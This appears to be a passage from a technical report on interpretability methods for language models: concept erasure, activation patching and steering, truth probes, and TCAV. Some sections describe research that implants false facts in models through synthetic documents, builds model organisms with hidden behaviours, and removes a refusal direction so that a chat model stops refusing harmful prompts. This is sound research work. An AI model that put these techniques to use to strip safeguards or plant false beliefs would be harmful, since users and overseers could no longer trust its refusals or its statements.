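r(h) = h − [δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed here to be invertible). The bracket contains a rescaled score from linear discriminant analysis, and the method subtracts that multiple of δ.

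Suppose δ is (2, 1), the overall mean is zero, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Then Σ⁻¹δ is (0.5, 1). For the activation (2, 0), the bracket is 1/2, so LEACE moves it to (1, −0.5). Projecting out δ in the ordinary way would also make the means equal, but it would move this activation further, to (0.4, −0.8). The mean squared change over all activations is 2.5 with LEACE and 3.4 with the ordinary projection.

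*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers average loss but not ranking. Suppose every negative example scores 0 on some linear scale, while two-thirds of the positive examples score 1 and the rest score −2. Both classes have a mean of 0, but a positive example outranks a negative one two-thirds of the time, so the AUC is 0.67. An analyst who checks an erasure by AUC may therefore find a signal even though the guarantee holds.

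*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT, one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and a classifier could still beat guessing, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP's peak may reflect general damage from removing hundreds of dimensions. Linear probes for parts of speech do best at layers earlier than 11, so in this case the layer with the best probe score was not the one where the model relied on the property most.

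Erasing a property at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can rebuild it. *LEACE* also introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer, from first to last. Each edit changes what the next layer receives, so the method fits each eraser on activations computed with the earlier erasers in place. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better) after scrubbing part-of-speech information. SAL is an earlier one-step eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates.

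| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The random control had almost no effect, so these models appear to rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. But the size of the effect of erasing them depends on the eraser, and some of it probably comes from removing other information too. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models tested did worse than a predictor that uses only word frequency. Removing parts of speech alone should not erase a model's information about which words are common.

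### Changing a property instead of removing it

Removing an encoding shows whether the model needs it. An analyst can also change the encoded value and check whether the output changes to match. If the model uses its encoding of whether a subject is singular, changing that encoding from singular to plural should make the model prefer the verb "lock" to "locks".

One way is to push an activation across the probe's boundary. For a probe with score w·h + b, a simple version is

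h′ = h − (1 + α) [(w·h + b) / ‖w‖²] w

Setting α to 0 moves the activation to the boundary, where the probe favors neither class, and setting α to 1 moves it to the other side, as far from the boundary as it started. In the earlier example, with h = (3, 1), w = (1, 1) and b = 0, the score starts at 4. The edit gives (1, −1) with a score of 0 when α is 0, and (−1, −3) with a score of −4 when α is 1. The edited activations are called counterfactual activations because they represent what the model might have computed if the property had been different.

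Patching copies an activation from one run into the same place in another, so the new value comes from a real input. Geiger and colleagues use this to test exact predictions. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, by first computing x + y at some location and then adding z. On (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6. If we replace the value at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the small network at the start of this section, patching the first unit would leave the output at 6, so the test would correctly rule out that unit.

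They applied the same test to a BERT model fine-tuned to judge the logical relation between artificial sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". The model was right on 88.5% of a difficult test set, and patching showed that it partly followed the step-by-step procedure that had generated the correct labels. Patching found no sign of that procedure in a recurrent network that scored 46%.

Patching a whole activation also transfers everything else encoded there. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower version that transfers only the part a probe has identified. If h₁ comes from an input with the property and h₂ from one without it, the patched activation is

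h₂′ = h₂ + [(h₁ − h₂)·w / ‖w‖²] w

If the output for the second input then shifts towards what the property would predict, the model uses information along w.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model generates text. It is easy to do, but a large enough vector may change the output even if the model rarely makes use of that direction on ordinary inputs. The analyst should compare it with random vectors of the same length and try several strengths. (Gradient-based concept scores estimate the effect of a very small change without editing the activations.)

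### Objections to edited activations

An edit can leave a non-linear copy of the property behind. Suppose the property is whether two coordinates have the same sign, and both coordinates average zero in each class. The class means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer could still compute the property by multiplying the coordinates. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can hide a property from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that produced the data is known in detail. A practical check is to train a new non-linear probe on the edited activations. If the probe can still predict the property, finding that the edit doesn't change the model's behavior is weak evidence that the model ignores the property.

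Elazar and colleagues hold that a model cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than guessing. This example shows that the rule is too strong when the probe is linear.

An edit may also remove too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, built a setting that made it as easy as possible for a probe to use only the features of the target concept, but the probe still put weight on other features. For example, if an analyst wants to erase praise from a model's representations of film reviews, and most favourable reviews in the training set are also long, a probe for praise may rely partly on length. Projecting out the probe's direction would then also change the encoding of length. The random-direction control does not detect this, because random directions are unlikely to carry much information about length.

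If the probe is trained on data in which praise and length are independent, length doesn't help it predict praise. Giving the correct label back to the model, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a useful further check. It doesn't prove that the edit removed only the intended information, because the retrained layers may learn to compensate for other missing information.

A removal test can miss a property that the model uses if there is a backup pathway, as Barez and colleagues warn. Suppose two units both encode that a request is harmful, and the model refuses if either is active. Switching off one unit doesn't change the response to a harmful request, which wrongly suggests that the model does not use that unit. But patching can show that the unit's activity is sufficient for refusal, because switching it on during a harmless request makes the model refuse. Removal tests only whether the encoding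 is necessary, so running both tests will catch cases that one alone would miss. Erasing the property everywhere at once also helps when the pathways are in different layers, although larger edits do more unintended damage to the model.

Edited activations may also be unlike anything the model normally produces. No English noun lacks grammatical number, so it is unclear what a model should do with an activation for "boy" that is neither singular nor plural. Changing the activation from singular to plural at least has a natural counterpart in "boys". Patching uses an activation from a real input, but inserting it into a different context can still create an unusual combination.

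*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) changes the input sentence instead of editing the model's activations. In Spanish, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código", with the article and adjective changed to agree with the noun. The meaning is the same except for the programmer's gender, so comparing the activations the model computes for the two sentences shows how gender affects them.

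These pairs also exposed a weakness in ordinary probes. Probes for gender were more than 90% accurate on activations that summarised whole sentences from the original data, but only about 60% accurate on data that included the altered sentences. Much of their original accuracy evidently came from features of the sentences other than gender.

But changing the input cannot by itself show which internal encoding the output depends on. In the small adding network, changing x alters both the unit that affects the output and the one that does not. A good compromise is to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, then patch activations from one sentence into the other.

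### Measuring how well an edit works

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how completely various edits change the target property and how much they disturb another one. They used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, which determines whether the verb should be "locks" or "lock". The other property was whether the noun just before the blank ("keys") is singular or plural, which should not affect the verb.

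To judge the edits, they trained separate validation probes on sentences not used to construct the edits. They chose sentences in which the two properties were independent, so relying on the other noun would not help a probe predict the subject's number.

Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction comes to the goal of the edit. An edit from singular to plural should make the probe assign a probability of 1 to plural. An edit that removes number should leave it undecided. For a removal with two possible values, completeness is

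1 − 2 |p − 0.5|

where p is the probability that the validation probe gives to singular. If the probe still says singular with 90% probability, completeness is 0.2.

The measure of side effects compares the validation probe's prediction for the other property before and after the edit, and a score of 1 means no change. Canby and colleagues call it selectivity, although it is unrelated to the control-task selectivity of a probe. Their overall reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite having no side effects.

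They compared three kinds of edit. INLP and RLACE remove linear information. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes activations across their boundaries. The gradient-based methods search for a small change that makes a neural-network probe predict the opposite value. These are the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Other property preserved | Reliability |
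|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear change of value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based change of value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient-based change of value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient-based change of value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep did best in the last layer and the two before it. In layers 1 to 9, the gradient-based methods were more reliable, and no method worked well everywhere. Before any edits, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. At most settings, using AlterRep on the last layer reduced this to nearly zero, so BERT almost always chose the form that matched the edited subject. This is strong evidence that the last layer's encoding of number controls the verb.

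Canby and colleagues reply in part that Kumar and colleagues criticized only removal. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to use the remaining information after further training, whereas explaining an existing model requires knowing what it already uses. The results from Canby and colleagues support changing a property rather than removing it. But AlterRep still disturbed the other property, so side effects remain a concern.

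Removal may also work better than its low scores indicate. The validation probes were not trained on activations without grammatical number, so they would not necessarily output 50% for them. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation too, but they take it as a sign that removal is a poor test. They studied only one model, one task and two properties with two values each, and did not include LEACE. An analyst studying a current fine-tuned model should therefore measure completeness and side effects again instead of assuming that AlterRep will be best.

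### What a result supports for a fine-tuned model

The model discussed earlier, which was fine-tuned to label film reviews, encodes in its activations whether the word order is intact. An analyst might reverse this encoding at layer 8 and find that many labels switch from positive to negative, while random edits of the same size have little effect. This would show that the labels depend on the part of the activations that the edit changed, at that layer and for that kind of review. To attribute the effect to word order, the analyst would also need evidence that the edit left other properties, such as the presence of negative words, largely unchanged.

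If the labels don't switch, the analyst has found no evidence that the model uses the edited encoding. The model could still use word order at another layer, in a non-linear form, or through a backup pathway. A null result is stronger evidence if the edit passes a completeness check and the analyst has tried both removal and reversal at several layers. The analyst can also check the test by editing a property that the model must use, such as whether the review contains praise. If that edit changes nothing either, the test is probably too weak to detect use.

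Even a clear positive result says nothing about whether fine-tuning was responsible. For that, the analyst has to run the same test on the base model. Suppose two chat models answer the same questions, and the analyst records the share of answers that change after each edit. The fine-tuned model's results are the same in both of these hypothetical cases:

| Model | Edit to the property | Random edit of the same size | Difference |
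|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 40% | 3% | 37 points |
| Base model, case A | 38% | 2% | 36 points |
| Base model, case B | 5% | 3% | 2 points |

If the base model already used the property about as much as the fine-tuned model does, fine-tuning explains little of that use. If the use is new but a probe scores equally well on both models, fine-tuning probably connected an existing encoding to the output instead of creating one. Testing whether the particular training data caused the new use requires a control model fine-tuned on different data.

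The analyst should locate the property separately in each model, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that encodes it. An edit fitted to the base model might miss part of the encoding in the fine-tuned one, making it look as if the model uses the property less after fine-tuning. The edits should also be about equally complete in both models.

The outputs have to be comparable too. A base model without a classification layer produces no labels for film reviews, so the analyst could train such a layer on its frozen activations. The test would then show whether the new layer relies on word order, which is weaker evidence about the base model. Both versions of a chat model produce next-token probabilities, but the base model may be so bad at the task that its answers are close to random. An edit then can't lower its accuracy much, even if the model uses the property. Measuring the change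 in the probability of each answer can reveal a dependence that doesn't show up in accuracy.

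## Testing whether a model has learned a fact as true

Most cake recipes call for an oven at about 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on documents from an imaginary world in which the usual temperature is 450°F. The model then gave 450°F as its answer. Saying that the model has learned a false fact could mean three things.

To say a fact, a model only has to produce the right words when prompted. It encodes the fact if its activations carry the information, whether or not it ever states it. To treat the fact as true, the model must use it in tasks that never mention it, such as applying a fact about cooking when writing code for a smart oven, and keep to it when someone argues against it. We might also expect its activations for the claim to resemble those for ordinary true statements.

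### Direct questions and cloze tests

The simplest test is to ask. The answer may depend on the wording of the question, however, and on chance when the model samples its words. A cloze test reduces the role of chance by comparing the probabilities of fixed completions. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", where Tavoxidine is a name they made up. The score is

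P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)]

after an adjustment for the length of each completion. They averaged it over seven phrasings and several system prompts.

The wording still matters a lot. The team tried fifteen phrasings on chat models before any further fine-tuning and kept seven. The opening "In truth, Tavoxidine is" did not separate real things from made-up ones at all. Even for four of the seven they kept, the two completions together typically had less than 5% of the probability in Qwen3-14B, so the score compared two unlikely words. To check the scores, the team sampled full replies and had another model judge them. The group averages from the two methods had a correlation of 0.974, but the levels could differ widely. After one kind of fine-tuning, the cloze test gave well-known fictional entities a 53% chance of being real, while the sampled replies gave 30%. Cloze scores are therefore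 better for comparing models than for measuring how firmly one model holds a claim.

### How a truth probe works

An analyst can train a truth probe on true and false statements, then check whether it classifies a disputed claim as true or false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to read the activations. They gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to label TRUE or FALSE, and copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". The answer shifted towards TRUE when they copied activations at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last tokens of the prompt, just before the answer. They trained their probes at the end of the statement, before the model starts choosing its answer.

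In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have used something more general than specific words.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They added it to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. If d is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect on false statements is

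(d after the edit − d for false statements) / (d for true statements − d for false statements)

so 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels genuine true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements about Spanish words and 0.97 on true ones.

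### Synthetic documents and the cake-baking model

Slocum and colleagues taught their models false facts by synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that assume a claim is true. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, developed ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the texts. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

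They compared this method with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one part of a fact. They tested three properties using 24 false facts.

Generality is whether the model applies the claim in other contexts. The team asked the model to write code and web pages that depended on the claim, to describe the claim's consequences, and to make rough estimates that the claim should affect, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, but AlphaEdit did poorly. A model trained on a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

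Robustness is whether the model keeps treating the claim as true when challenged. The team warned the model that its fine-tuning had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, or had a second model argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while those trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to it. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference in a test on Qwen3-32B. However, whether a model treats a claim as true can depend on the task: the model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as an error in someone else's text.

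*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method between prompting and implanting facts directly by fine-tuning. It trains a model on synthetic documents to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but under repeated challenge the model abandoned these claims more easily than claims implanted directly by fine-tuning.

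The third property is that the model represents the implanted fact internally as it does genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained a new truth probe on each edited model, using general-knowledge questions with right and wrong answers. They counted a success only when the probe labelled the implanted answer true and the original answer false. By this measure, synthetic documents and prompting both succeeded for most facts. But the prompted models abandoned many of these claims when challenged in an argument, so a standard truth probe cannot distinguish a claim that a model will maintain under argument from one it has accepted temporarily.

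A stricter test looked for any direction that could expose the implanted falsehoods. The team put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The implanted true facts kept the probe from succeeding merely by recognising material from synthetic documents. The results for synthetic document fine-tuning depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

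| Kind of false fact | Example | Standard probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in 2025 | Mostly passed as true | All passed as true |
| Event the training data cover | A golfer turned down a move to a rival league in 2022 | Mostly passed as true | Three of five passed as true |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly passed as true | Detected |
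| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often detected | Detected |

The facts that passed most easily, those about recent events, are the least impressive cases because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them, and the model often favoured the false version before any fine-tuning. The test used by Slocum and colleagues also doesn't fully support their claim that the facts that passed are "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. It showed that a direction learned from other topics did not distinguish these facts from genuine knowledge, but a direction specific to one of them might still do so.

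The team acknowledges that a probe detecting a claim doesn't show that the model takes the claim to be false, either. When they examined what the stricter probe responded to, they found features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have relied on their style.

### Grafting a belief onto a finished chat model

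Training a model to believe one claim can change what it believes about others. Nutter and colleagues worked with model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. They trained theirs on documents that described the behaviour and also treated an invented company, Nexus Research, as real. After this training, a chat model started to treat unrelated fictional things as real too, an effect the team calls reality drift. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

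Their remedy, grafting, trains on the documents at an earlier stage. They fine-tune the pre-trained model, before it has become a chat assistant, and record the change in its weights, Δ. They then add this change to the finished chat model:

grafted weights = chat model's weights + Δ

The table gives averages over four hidden behaviours. "Gap" is the average score of real entities minus that of made-up ones, in percentage points. A smaller gap than in the unmodified model means more reality drift.

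| Model | Version | Invented company and its products rated real (cloze) | Gap (cloze) | Gap (truth probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Unmodified chat model | 25.1% | 87.4 | 30.0 |
| | Documents applied to chat model | 95.1% | 31.4 | 9.7 |
| | Grafted | 98.1% | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Unmodified chat model | 38.5% | 78.0 | 28.6 |
| | Documents applied to chat model | 94.8% | 22.6 | 11.1 |
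| | Grafted | 97.8% | 66.1 | 20.7 |

Grafting implanted the target claims at least as strongly as direct training and did less damage to the distinction between real and made-up things. It also produced less of the intended behaviour, especially in Llama, but a separate test on five false facts suggests that it did less damage for reasons other than being a weaker intervention. Nutter and colleagues compared the grafted Qwen model with an earlier checkpoint of the directly trained one that held the false facts about as strongly (82% and 84%). The gap between real and made-up things was 80.5 points in the grafted model and 60.3 in the checkpoint, compared with 87.3 before any training.

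The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on the unmodified chat model, using 1,600 statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts, and then frozen. The team considered only layers at least 40% of the way through the model and kept those where the probe's AUC on its training data was at least 0.95. This is a weak criterion because it measures performance on training data, and apparently every layer in the allowed range met it (25 of Qwen's 41 layers and 49 of Llama's 81). As a better check, the team trained the probe on three kinds of statement and tested it on the fourth. The average AUC was 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama, though Qwen's worst single result was 0.615.

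The team also checked whether fine-tuning had made the probe less accurate. They applied it to general factual statements in each fine-tuned model, using the chat format without a system prompt:

| Model | Unmodified | Grafted | Documents applied to chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.939 |

The probe still worked, but it lost more accuracy in the directly trained models, which may partly explain their smaller gap. These AUCs also don't show whether the probe's scores have shifted or bunched together, which would change the gap. In the directly trained Llama, the scores moved closer together and the gap fell from 28.6 points to 11.1, but the probe still mostly ranked real entities above made-up ones, with an AUC of 0.89. In the directly trained Qwen, the probe ranked them poorly, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with 0.78 after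 grafting.

Cloze tests and probes also gave different results for the drift in Qwen. In the cloze tests, real entities kept their high scores and the scores of made-up ones rose. In the probe results, real entities fell from 76% to 60% after direct training, while made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. Grafting did better on both measures, but the cloze results suggest that the model became more likely to treat made-up entities as real, while the probe results suggest mainly that it became less likely to treat real entities as real.

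### Which directions survive chat training

A frozen truth probe is useful only if fine-tuning leaves the truth direction roughly unchanged. In *How Post-training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on pre-trained models and the chat models made from them. They computed a difference-of-means direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the Llama-3.1-8B chat model, the pre-trained model's direction ranged from 2.3 points less accurate than the chat model's own direction to 3.8 points more accurate. Adding or subtracting either direction changed the chat model's answers by about the same amount.

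Du and colleagues read the activation at the last token of a prompt that first gives four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark found that activations there can encode the answer the model is about to give, so the direction that carried over may partly represent answering TRUE. *Social Priors* (2026) avoids this problem by reading the last token of a statement presented on its own. Its truth probe, trained on Qwen3-32B and then frozen, had an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 on held-out statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. But at a threshold that accepted only 1% of false statements, it typically caught just half of the true ones.

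Chat training also changed little about where facts are stored in a model. Du and colleagues used patching to map which layers and tokens affected a true-or-false answer, and the maps for the pre-trained and chat Llama models had correlations above 0.98. Activations from the pre-trained model almost always worked when copied into the chat model, but copying in the other direction often failed. This suggests that chat training added new ways of representing facts and left the old ones working.

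Refusal was different. Du and colleagues took the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts as the refusal direction. They then removed it from the chat model on harmful prompts, which should reduce refusals, and added it on harmless prompts, which should cause them:

| Source of the direction | Refusals of harmful prompts after removal | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
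|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98% | 0% |
| Pre-trained model | 95% | 8% |
| Model after supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Chat model itself | 1% | 100% |

The pre-trained model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model, but adding it to the model with only supervised fine-tuning made that model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. The pre-trained model itself refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so its direction may represent harmful content more than refusal. This would fit Tsatsos's finding that frozen probes for harmful requests keep working after fine-tuning. A model could keep encoding harm in much the same way while chat training builds a new connection from that encoding to refusal.

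### Facts a model encodes but does not state

The cake-baking model states something false, and an analyst wants to know how deep the claim goes. The opposite case is a model that encodes a correct answer and does not give it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure this by ranking. For each question they collect correct and incorrect answers, score them all, and define

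K = the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher K than any score computed from its output probabilities. The experiments compared a linear probe with three output scores: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct.

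One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a 76% probability and "Volvo" about 1%. There were two correct answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 0.375. Asking the model to check each answer raised K to 0.625, and the probe ranked every pair correctly.

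Gekhman and colleagues tested three chat models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was higher than the best output score in every case, by 40% on average, but by 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples.

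This is good evidence that a model can encode facts it doesn't say, but the paper goes too far in saying that the model "knows perfectly" in these cases. Ranking the right answer first is a lower standard than treating it as true. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" the highest score for the B58, but that was only 0.465, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected every answer. The probe was also trained on labelled answers and the output scores were not, which may explain part of its advantage. Because the study did not compare the chat models with their pre-trained versions, it can't show whether fine-tuning hid the knowledge.

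### Truth or what people commonly say

The main objection to truth probes is that they may detect how common or plausible a statement is. True statements are usually both, so a probe could score highly on ordinary facts without detecting whether the model takes them to be true.

A truth probe usually detects more than whether text is probable. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probability assigned by LLaMA-2-70B had a correlation of 0.85 with truth. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely word after "The city of Paris is not in". Truth probes can succeed on both kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings, and those probes did worse than guessing on some sets of true and false statements.

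Steering is limited evidence that a direction represents truth, because other directions can also change a model's true-or-false answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for likely text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements about Spanish words, not far below the 0.85 for the truth direction.

Uncontroversial statements, like those in *The Geometry of Truth*, make it harder to tell whether a probe detects truth or common belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined falsehoods that people accepted in some past era. The direction separating these from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe was not simply detecting what people once believed. The paper still warns that its probe may track coherence or likelihood.

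Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of why a truth direction would arise. In their small artificial model, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so recognising which kind of text it is processing helps the model predict what comes next. A direction learned this way might represent what the current text treats as true. That would explain why a system prompt alone could make Slocum and colleagues' standard probe classify false claims as true. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar in conversation. When a probe was trained on the model's first answer and then frozen, its output followed whichever answer the model kept after the user replied.

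When a truth probe labels an implanted false claim about gravity or Roman concrete as true, it isn't simply tracking the facts or general opinion, since both contradict the claim. But the synthetic documents assert the claim thousands of times, so it is the common view in the model's recent training data. A useful control would be to fine-tune another model on documents that repeat the claim just as often but present it as fiction. If the probe also labelled the claim true in that model, it would be detecting repetition.

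Nutter and colleagues' famous fictional characters do not reliably provide this control, even though people write about them constantly. The probe separated real entities from famous fictional ones less well than from made-up ones, but two of its four test statements fail to distinguish the real from the fictional. One is that the entity exists "in reality, in fiction, or in legend", which is as true of Sherlock Holmes as of Marie Curie.

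Truth probes also usually have only two classes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for adding a third, to cover statements where what the model has learned supports neither the claim nor its negation. It also reports that common linear classifiers do not find a reliable direction for truth. With only two classes, a score near the middle is ambiguous. The probe gave the made-up entities a 45% chance of being real in the unmodified Qwen model, which could mean either that the model had no information about them or that its evidence was mixed.

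*Social Priors* describes a way of checking a probe that suits fine-tuned models well. Each of the paper's models learned one of four descriptions of the world. If a probe detects what a model treats as true, negating a claim from that model's own description should lower the probe's score, and negating a claim from the other three should raise it. A probe that responds to familiar wording would not show this reversal. For the cake-baking model, the analyst could score "Cakes bake at 450°F", "Cakes bake at 350°F" and the negation of each, before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the scores for the 450°F claim and the negation of the 350°F claim should rise, and the other two should fall. The analyst would still need the smart-oven task to test whether the model acts on the claim, and the four-turn argument to test whether it keeps to it.

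## Scoring named concepts and clustering unnamed ones

Like probing, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts with a concept the analyst has chosen, but it measures how the model's output would change with more of that concept. In clustering, the analyst groups similar activations without choosing a concept first, then tries to work out what the members of each group have in common.

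### From a set of examples to a score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed TCAV for image classifiers. One of their examples is whether stripes matter when a network classifies a picture as a zebra. For the film-review classifier, the analyst might ask whether praise for the acting matters to the label "favourable". The procedure has four steps:

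1. Collect examples of the concept, such as sentences that praise the acting, and a set of random sentences.
2. Run both sets through the model and train a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples.
3. Take a set of favourable reviews. For each one, compute the gradient of the class score (the number the model gives "favourable" before converting it to a probability) with respect to the activation, and multiply it by v.
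4. Report the share of reviews for which the result is positive.

If h(x) is the activation for input x, and g is the function by which the rest of the model turns an activation into the class score, then

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five reviews:

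| Gradient | Product with (0.6, 0.8) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | yes |
| (0, −1) | −0.8 | no |
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | no |
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| (−1, 2) | 1.0 | yes |

Three of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

Even a meaningless set of examples produces a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set in each run. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) builds the random baseline into the score by counting the inputs for which the model is more sensitive to the concept than to a random one.

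The test detects concept vectors that change with the random examples. But every run uses the same concept examples, so a badly chosen set can still pass. A tiny effect can also pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is highly significant, even though it is only 0.02 above 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could check independently. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the captions were wrong. They then ran the networks on pictures without captions. A network that still recognised the object had evidently learned to use the picture. The TCAV scores agreed with this check. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and for cucumbers, the picture mattered more when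 the captions were less reliable. This evidence is encouraging but covers only four image networks and two of the three classes. Removing the captions also shows only whether the picture was sufficient, not whether the caption had any influence.

### How the score differs from a probe and from an intervention

According to *α-TCAV* (2026), the accuracy of the linear classifier in step 2 shows whether the model encodes the concept, and the gradients show whether the model uses it. The accuracy is an ordinary probe score. The gradients add information about the output, but they don't show use in this report's sense, because TCAV doesn't change any activation.

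A gradient predicts the effect of a very small step, and a larger step can have the opposite effect. For example, if moving an activation a distance s along the concept vector changes the class score by s − s², the gradient at the starting point is 1, so TCAV counts the input as positive. But a step of 2 lowers the class score by 2. Erasing or reversing the concept is usually a large step, so a removal test can give a different result from TCAV.

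The score also depends on which direction the classifier finds. The small adding network from the discussion of removal tests has hidden units x + y, x + y + z and z. Its output is the second unit, so the gradient is (0, 1, 0) for every input. A probe can recover x + y perfectly from the first unit alone, along (1, 0, 0), or by subtracting the third unit from the second, along (0, 1, −1). The first direction gives a TCAV score of 0, and the second gives a score of 1.

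The score is also always exactly 0 or 1 when the chosen layer feeds directly into a linear classification layer, because the gradient is then the same for every input and all the signs agree. A score of 1 there doesn't mean the concept is especially important.

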